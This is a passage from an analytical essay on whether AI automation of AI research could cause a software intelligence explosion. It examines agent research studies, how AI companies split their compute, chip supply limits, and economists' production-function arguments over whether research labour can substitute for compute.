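- The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question.
- The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result.
- The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing time.
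- Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, though they recruited collaborators who disagree.
- They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its public version, Fable 5, to do frontier AI research.

Reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewer found many of the same faults. More time might not have helped much either, because the Opus agents stopped looking for new approaches early on and left money unspent. A bigger problem is that the sample was only two projects. They show that AI agents can be capable engineers with poor research judgement, but not how common this weakness is or how long it will last. Companies might be able to remove it by using AI reviews as a score in training, but nobody knows whether the AI reviewer can recognise a good paper,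 because both of these were bad.

The study also tested agents working alone for days. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the persona agent to keep exploring. In their own essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to speed up work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in every area.

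### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company uses agents alongside its staff. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, agents needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) gives the same figure but describes the tasks as ones that took the agents four to eight hours. That could be a much larger amount of human work, since agents often finish a task faster than a person would.

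Under either reading, the figure excludes failed tasks. It also excludes the time people spent helping, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. If a six-hour task takes 15 minutes of someone's attention, one person could oversee 24 times as much work as they could do alone. If the task takes two hours of attention, they could oversee only three times as much.

eWeek reports that the agents spent most of their work on coding, running evaluations and fixing infrastructure, and only a small part on high-level planning. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which are decisions that the agents in the Kirgis study made badly.

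### When the human share keeps shrinking

The examples so far assume that the share of work AI can't do is fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a share that keeps shrinking as AI improves but never reaches zero. Tadepalli uses this model to examine whether a software intelligence explosion can still happen with a fixed number of human researchers and chips.

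In the model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of output on one makes up only partly for a shortage on another. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is zero, this is the limit from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value, taken from an economic model of AI automation, and tries values from 0 to 0.83. The choice makes an enormous difference to how much research the same staff could do:

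| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

A company gets near this ceiling only if it has enough AI labour. Because the number of chips is fixed, automating more tasks leaves less computing power for each one. The supply of AI labour grows only when AI can do more research per chip.

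An explosion therefore needs progress on both fronts, and each has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Every doubling of total research effort must more than double efficiency, and it must also more than double the ceiling. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings in each case the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Using continuous yearly growth rates, the central estimates are:

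efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.92 means efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the 0.86 means research staff grew about 2.4-fold. In the second line, 1.93 is the growth rate of METR's time horizons since 2023, and 0.46 is the part of that growth that comes from better software. The 1.31 converts longer horizons into automated work. With this value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

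Each doubling of research effort thus raises the ceiling about 11-fold but efficiency only 2.1-fold, barely above the required twofold. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. In 49% of them, efficiency rose enough and the human share shrank fast enough to meet both conditions. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. In 7% the only failure was that the human share shrank too slowly, and in the last 7% both conditions failed. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. Estimates of efficiency growth alone range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

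If the model is right, progress can accelerate even while a few tasks still require people, provided the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. A more likely obstacle would be AI failing to become cheaper to run. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow research even if that share shrank fast enough and AI became cheaper. It also represents better-than-human research taste only as greater efficiency on one task, and it doesn't cover full automation.

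The estimate for the shrinking human share is also less certain than the simulations suggest. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and it uses METR's 96 benchmark tasks to represent all of AI research. But an experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that a dataset is too small to settle a question, and the agents in the Kirgis study repeatedly got this wrong. If research contains many short decisions like that, AI with longer horizons will automate less of it than the model assumes. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of task in its own model research. Those ratings would be a better basis for the estimate, but Tadepalli could not use them because Anthropic has published only the totals.

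## How much compute AI companies have for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, but even an AI that could do every research task would need chips to run experiments. An AI company uses its chips mainly for experiments, the final training runs that produce its released models, serving customers, and running AI agents for its own staff. Until the company gets more chips, it can give more to one use only by taking them from another.

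### How companies divide their chips

The best-documented breakdown of an AI company's compute spending is OpenAI's for 2024. The research institute Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch guessed that the cost was spread over two years, which makes $2 billion for research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch combines them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

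Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 90 to 165 days of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in that period cost about $500 million. That was 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and about 7% of its total compute spending. Serving customers took 26% of the total, and the other two-thirds went to the rest of R&D. That remainder covers synthetic training data and unreleased models as well as experiments, so the share for experiments alone is unknown.

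Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings disclose their spending on R&D compute. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of the computation itself would be higher, because a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run when jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs.

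The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and about 7% to serving free users. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't break that down further. If final training runs took a tenth of this 66%, as at OpenAI in 2024, more than half of Anthropic's compute went to experiments, data generation and agents.

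Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it has, yet it keeps two-thirds of it for itself. This weakens Lambert's doubt that companies short of compute would give much of it to AI agents doing research, although Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its share its agents use.

The split also limits how much R&D compute a company could gain by turning customers away. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers entirely, it would have had at most 51% more compute for R&D. Any larger increase has to come from new chips or better use of existing ones.

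### What agents take from experiments

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects how the leading company would divide its compute as AI takes over research. The table gives percentages of the company's total compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
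| Experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| AI agents doing research | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring AI output | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Dean calls this breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He keeps the agents' share at 6% in 2027 because the company would already have plenty of AI labour, and running more agents would leave too few chips for experiments.

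In an example with made-up numbers, a company splits 100,000 research chips between running AI agents and running experiments. Each copy of an agent uses one chip and can prepare one experiment a week. Each experiment then needs 20 chips for a week.

| Share of chips given to agents | Experiments the agents can prepare each week | Experiments the other chips can run each week | Experiments completed each week |
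|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Giving AI agents a larger share of a company's chips increases the number of experiments until that share reaches about 5%. Beyond that, the agents prepare experiments faster than the remaining chips can run them, so each extra agent makes the queue longer. Giving the agents half the chips would be worthwhile only if their extra work made each experiment almost twice as informative. Whether it could depends on how far labour can replace compute.

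In this example, if each chip could run two copies of an agent, the company would need only 2.4% of its chips for agents and would complete only about 2% more experiments. But if the same software advance also halved the number of chips each experiment needs, the company could run twice as many experiments.

Faster agents use more compute for each piece of work. In one of Dean's calculations for 2027, a set of chips can run 440,000 copies of a model at 45 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each fast copy is 30 times as fast, but together the fast copies produce about a fifteenth as much text. The superhuman coder milestone requires both many copies and high speed at once.

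Today's agents are expensive enough for the trade-off to matter. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent $3,000 in just over two days, or about half a million dollars a year. At that rate, 6% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have kept about 2,000 agents running. That is fewer than one for every two employees, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The true number would be higher, perhaps several times higher, because running an agent costs an AI company less than it charges customers, but it would still be far below the 300,000 copies that Dean expects the leading company to run in early 2027.

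### What limits the supply of chips

Dean expected two manufacturing steps to limit chip production until the end of 2027. These were advanced packaging, which connects processors to their memory, and making the memory itself, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory. He forecast that chip output would grow 1.65-fold a year and computing power for a given chip size 1.35-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He thought factories could make enough of the silicon itself until 2027, after which limited factory capacity would slow growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year.

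Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Demand grew even faster, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Chips also need electricity and a finished data centre. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because installation takes time. OpenAI reports the size of its data centres by their power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts such figures into chip counts using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each type draws.

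The table separates compute that was running at the end of 2025 from compute that companies or outside forecasters expect.

| Company or site | Running at the end of 2025 | Planned or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 5–6 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | About 1.4 GW by OpenAI's estimate, probably over 1 million H100-equivalents | 5–6 GW by the end of 2026 |
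| Colossus 1 and 2, xAI's data centres in Memphis | About 550,000 H100-equivalents | About 1.4 million at Colossus 2 alone |

One of the largest sites was Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had about 300,000 more. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's supply.

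Money is a looser limit for now, at least for the leading companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier while its compute costs rose 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Money may become a tighter limit for the industry as a whole. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already uses up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

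Even a rich company can't get chips quickly. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. By November 2026 it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that only $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the contracted capacity may never arrive. The largest deal for Nvidia chips, with SpaceXAI, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

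Anthropic needed more compute immediately in the third quarter, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter.

These delays matter most after superhuman coding arrives. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. A company that ordered chips at the start of that period would receive few of them before it ended, so it would have to rely on chips it already had or had on order.

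### Signs of scarcity inside the companies

Much of the evidence that compute is scarce is about service to customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic. It also says that botched attempts to free up compute made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worse at least three times, once for more than a month. But a company that reserves compute for research could run short for customers and still have plenty for experiments.

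OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI until the company dissolved it in 2024, also struggled to get the compute it wanted. That may reflect the team's priority within OpenAI more than a general shortage. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and thought that running many experiments was much less useful. If he is right, AI agents that prepare thousands of small experiments would add little, because the experiments that matter take the most chips.

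How much compute limits a company's research depends on how much its least valuable experiments contribute. Showing that every chip is busy isn't enough to settle this, since a company with twice as many would soon find work for those too. The six AI safety researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of their compute, which suggests that most of their chips were running experiments of fairly low value. Staff who train the largest models probably depend more on compute.

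### Whether compute has fallen short of AI 2027

AI 2027 assumes that the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The table compares Dean's forecasts with later estimates and plans. The averages for OpenAI assume steady growth through each year.

| Measure | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
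| Leading company's average, 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's average, 2026 | 4 million | About 3.7 million if OpenAI's stock quadruples again |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW planned for 2027 (OpenAI) |

So far, the supply of compute is no reason to expect superhuman coding later than AI 2027 forecast. The figures for 2026 and 2027 still depend on plans, but Epoch AI describes OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, as a commitment.

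The scenario's assumptions about experiments are harder to defend. In Dean's projections, the compute used for experiments grows about 500-fold between 2024 and late 2027, because the company's total compute grows 60-fold and the share for experiments rises from 4% to 35%. But by Epoch's figures, OpenAI used about two-thirds of its 2024 compute for R&D other than final training runs, and much of that may have been for experiments. Part of the gap comes from how the two sources categorize compute. Dean counts synthetic data separately and puts 40% of compute under training runs, while Epoch estimates that final runs used only 7%. Many of the runs that Dean counts as training were probably tests or failed attempts.

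If experiments already took 30% of compute in 2024, raising their share to 35% would add almost nothing, and experiment compute would grow about 70-fold instead of 500-fold. That is still very fast, but companies would already have made most of the shift towards experiments that AI 2027 places in 2027, when OpenBrain needs it most.

Better efficiency could make up for some of this. Denain and Wu assume that even the final pre-training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai used only 15–35% of their chips' peak speed, and experiments usually do worse. AI engineers that prevented failed jobs and kept chips busy would therefore let a company run more experiments on the same hardware. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for the same test, perhaps by a factor of 2.5 each year if Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth holds for experiments.

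That saving disappears if researchers have to test ideas on ever larger models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, after increasing it about 100-fold with each earlier generation. Because research budgets were still growing, this left more compute for experiments relative to the largest training runs. Epoch expected training runs to grow again with GPT-6, which would mean realistic tests would need more compute.

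Growth in total compute will also be hard to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's AI compute in use at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would reach about 80% of the total within five years, and after that could grow only about as fast as chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

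Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, and companies could keep doing research on the chips they had. Someone who expects full coding automation in 2028 has little reason to expect a compute slowdown first, but a forecast of 2032, like Lifland's at the end of 2025, has to allow for several years in which compute grows more slowly than it does now.

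## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute

If a company's AI workers multiply faster than its chips, it can speed up research only by getting more out of each chip. Economists have long studied the same problem in factories, where owners choose between hiring workers and buying machines. Both sides of the dispute over whether research labour can make up for scarce compute use the economists' formula.

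### The production function

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. The one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour, K is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes. Enough labour can then make up for almost any shortage of chips, as enough people with sickles can do the work of a combine harvester. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, like drivers and lorries. A firm with ten lorries gains very little from its thousandth driver. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the pace of research approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K.

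At ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a). Every doubling of labour then speeds up research by the same percentage. Research speed has no ceiling, although each doubling of labour takes twice as many extra workers as the last.

The table gives the pace of research relative to today's if compute stays fixed and labour and compute have equal weight.

| Research labour | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) |
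|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Doubling the labour speeds up research by about 40% whichever value of ρ is right. With a thousand times the labour, the largest estimated speedup is more than six times the smallest. So ρ matters little while AI tools do the work of a few extra colleagues for each researcher, but a great deal once a company has hundreds of thousands of AI coders. It therefore affects the pace of progress after superhuman coding arrives much more than the arrival date.

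The weight a affects how much extra labour helps. If compute has two-thirds of the weight instead of half, doubling labour in the Cobb-Douglas case speeds up research by 26% instead of 41%. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum speedup from adding labour alone falls from 32 times to 7.6 times.

Guesses about this weight disagree. Lifland and Jurkovic thought a 50% productivity gain would make algorithms improve about 15% faster, which fits a weight of about two-thirds on compute. The six AI safety researchers expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of their compute, which implies a weight of only about 0.22 if Cobb-Douglas holds.

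### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI used the CES formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon run short of compute. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked for estimates from the rest of the economy. In 2014 the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that complementarity this strong would stop an explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

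Tom Davidson sets out this argument and his replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He could not tell how Epoch had arrived at "less than ten times", but he reconstructed the reasoning from the limit on research speed. At ρ = −0.4, research can never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a company has, and it would slow from even that pace as ideas get harder to find.

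If this value held for AI research, AI 2027's forecasts for the period after superhuman coding would be impossible without more chips. Its multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder would take more than a thousand times today's labour, and no amount of labour would produce a multiplier of 25.

Davidson had heard of estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100. He thinks all of them are a poor guide to AI research, partly because the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two in a typical study, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The first row of the table shows that doubling labour gives almost the same output for all three values of ρ, so a small error in the data could hide the difference between a ceiling of six and no ceiling.

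The factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's top employee instead of its median one. This objection to the factory studies holds only if smarter researchers learn more from each experiment. If being smarter counts only as extra labour, L rises but the ceiling does not move. The AI Futures Project makes the more favourable assumption, since its model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste.

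Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Davidson draws on the economist Charles Jones's 2003 suggestion that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well until they have invented new ways of working. Factories may need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks that fast AI workers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because a company would have to find out which new research methods work, and that could take experiments too.

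### Cheaper experiments and near-frontier experiments

A more basic objection is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability, so software progress would increase the number of experiments as well as the supply of research labour. Epoch's argument assumes that the number of experiments stays fixed.

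Davidson anticipates the sceptic's answer that the experiments that matter may be the near-frontier ones, close in size to the company's largest training runs. If each experiment uses 1% of the company's compute, for example, the company can never run more than 100 at once, however good its algorithms are.

He doubts that companies need such large experiments, because they may be able to extrapolate from small ones. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. He argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

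The historical argument counts strongly against the view that near-frontier experiments and labour can't replace each other at all. It is weaker against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers grew while the number of experiments fell. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a field with ten times the staff and half as many near-frontier experiments would still do research almost 50% faster.

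### How low the ceiling could be

Davidson also works backwards through the formula, starting from which ceilings are believable. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers, starting work tomorrow on today's chips, would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he somewhat doubts any figure below 30. These researchers could make experiments smaller and better, as Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect, and could make every part of the software more efficient, whereas a washing-machine factory has far less room for improvements of this kind.

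Davidson infers from this that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The AI Futures Project's median of −0.155 falls in that range, although its model also discounts labour and compute for running in parallel. Of the replies, this one affects Davidson's range most and is the furthest from any measurement. He converts an intuition about maximum speed into a value of ρ, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

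In his last reply, he questions whether research has a single bottleneck. In the CES formula with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits output. But there may be several ways to build much better AI, such as better software around existing models or models that generate their own training data, and a company could pick the one that needs the least compute. The bottleneck argument would then have to hold for all of them.

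If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, scarce compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion, when AI adds 10 to 1,000 times the human labour, but a large effect by the time AI adds 100,000 times. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. He therefore accepts that scarce compute could well prevent an explosion on that scale.

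### Applying the formula to the past

A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that the CES formula itself can give absurd results. The reader imagined an AI company with today's staff whose only computer was a man with an abacus. The formula limits the gains from extra compute in the same way as the gains from extra labour, so economists who assumed ρ = −0.4 would calculate that modern chips would make the company's research only a few times as fast.

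The field's history raises a similar problem. The reader estimated that since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the current boom, compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold and labour at the leading edge perhaps 1,000 to 10,000-fold. If labour and compute were in balance in 2012 and labour has since grown 1,000-fold, then at ρ = −0.4, doubling today's compute would speed up research by less than 1%, while doubling the staff would almost double its speed. If that were true, AI companies would be unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips.

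Davidson accepted this as a good argument against the simple formula and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He thought the argument was much weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has not risen by many factors of ten, so labour and experiments have stayed closer to balance. Defining K this way would also explain why companies keep spending more on compute, since they need more and more chips to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

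Davidson replied to the abacus example that extra staff would be almost worthless to such a company, so its economists would know at once that compute was the bottleneck. Today's AI companies pay very high salaries for good researchers and also want more chips, which suggests that neither input has become worthless yet. This supports giving both a substantial weight, but it doesn't show how quickly extra labour would lose its value.

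### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the effect of AI researchers without choosing a production function. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
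| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mix | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (chips × years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. It has few chips only to keep total compute the same, and the reader has to ignore practical details such as how long a training run takes on those chips.

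Greenblatt thinks that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If so, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also bring at least a tenfold gain, because it is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. His best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly but expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why the benefits of better labour would stop at roughly the level of today's human researchers.

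Greenblatt imagines aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly. An alien who doubted that faster employees would help much would be wrong, since human AI companies already have such employees.

The two steps are not exactly symmetrical. Extra people increasingly duplicate each other's work, so Greenblatt makes SlowCorp's workforce only five times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. He estimates that each change is worth about a factor of three. A week is also an awkward length for a human research project, which makes SlowCorp look worse than it should.

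The guess of a 20-fold speedup is higher than the CES formula suggests. Fifty times the speed and a threefold gain from having more researchers come to about 160 times the labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, that speeds up research about 13-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case, sevenfold at ρ = −0.2 and fourfold at ρ = −0.4. To reach 20, the better quality of the researchers would have to add a lot, or compute would need less than half the weight.

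One objection is that SlowCorp would fail for a reason unrelated to the value of labour. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader calculated that it would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher and asked what anyone would do with them. Researchers developed today's methods for today's mix of staff and chips. If SlowCorp had always had so few people and so much compute, it would have automated far more of its testing and learned to finish huge training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the reader could not say by how much. This weakens the argument, because the original SlowCorp's failure partly reflects a sudden change that AutomatedCorp's tireless staff could adapt to.

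Davidson returned to near-frontier experiments, asking whether researchers could have invented reasoning models by running any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Those models may have been too weak for such methods to show any benefit. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could train a smaller final model, so that its experiments would be close to that model's scale. That might mean training with a thousandth of the compute, a loss he equates to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If software progress were 20 times as fast, the company would make up that loss in a few months.

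The thought experiment helps check whether a forecaster's opinions are consistent. But its numbers are guesses about companies that have never existed, so it can't show that a 20-fold speed-up is more likely than a fourfold one.

### What companies' budgets reveal

AI companies' budgets provide some data on σ, which determines how many more chips a company buys per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.7, the company will use about five times as many chips per employee, and its spending on chips will halve relative to its wage bill. If σ is 1, it will use ten times as many, and the ratio of chip spending to wages will stay the same. If σ is 2, it will use 100 times as many, and spending on chips will rise tenfold relative to wages.

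Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and fitted this equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of compute. The constant can differ between companies to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

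They then fitted a version in which the second input is near-frontier experiments instead of total research compute. They measured the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by the compute for training the company's main models. This adds a term to the equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The table gives their estimates of σ. The standard errors in the first row account for correlation between observations from the same company, but not for errors in the data.

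| Data or method | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (standard error 0.34) | −0.10 (standard error 0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
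| Local wage levels used to correct for hidden causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

When compute is measured as total research compute, labour and compute are strong substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. At that value, and with equal weights on the two inputs, a thousand times the labour with the same compute would speed up research about 330-fold. When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead, σ can't be distinguished from zero (the theory rules out negative values). If σ is zero, extra labour without extra experiments would not speed up research at all.

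Both results come from the same history. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if chips could replace staff. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent relatively more on experiments as experiments became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

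Whitfill and Wu see a case for each version. The data on total research compute are better. However, if the version that uses total research compute were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This counts against that version but does not prove the alternative, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both equations are wrong.

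The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information reported that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every company and every year. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests a very different ratio, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of R&D compute. A ratio that changed over time would bias the estimates of σ, but a constant error would not, because it would shift every observation by the same amount.

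The assumption is a bigger problem for the estimates for near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of these experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate near zero can't come from observing companies run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The high estimate is also sensitive to how compute is priced. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when compute prices are calculated differently, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar in kind to the main ones. The estimate also falls to 0.89 if better algorithms are counted as a further fall in the price of compute, with efficiency doubling every eight months. That adjustment is reasonable, since companies care about how many experiments a dollar buys. At 0.89, labour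 and compute would be weak complements, close to Cobb-Douglas and within the range Davidson prefers, but the standard error of 0.10 means the estimate doesn't rule out weak substitutes.

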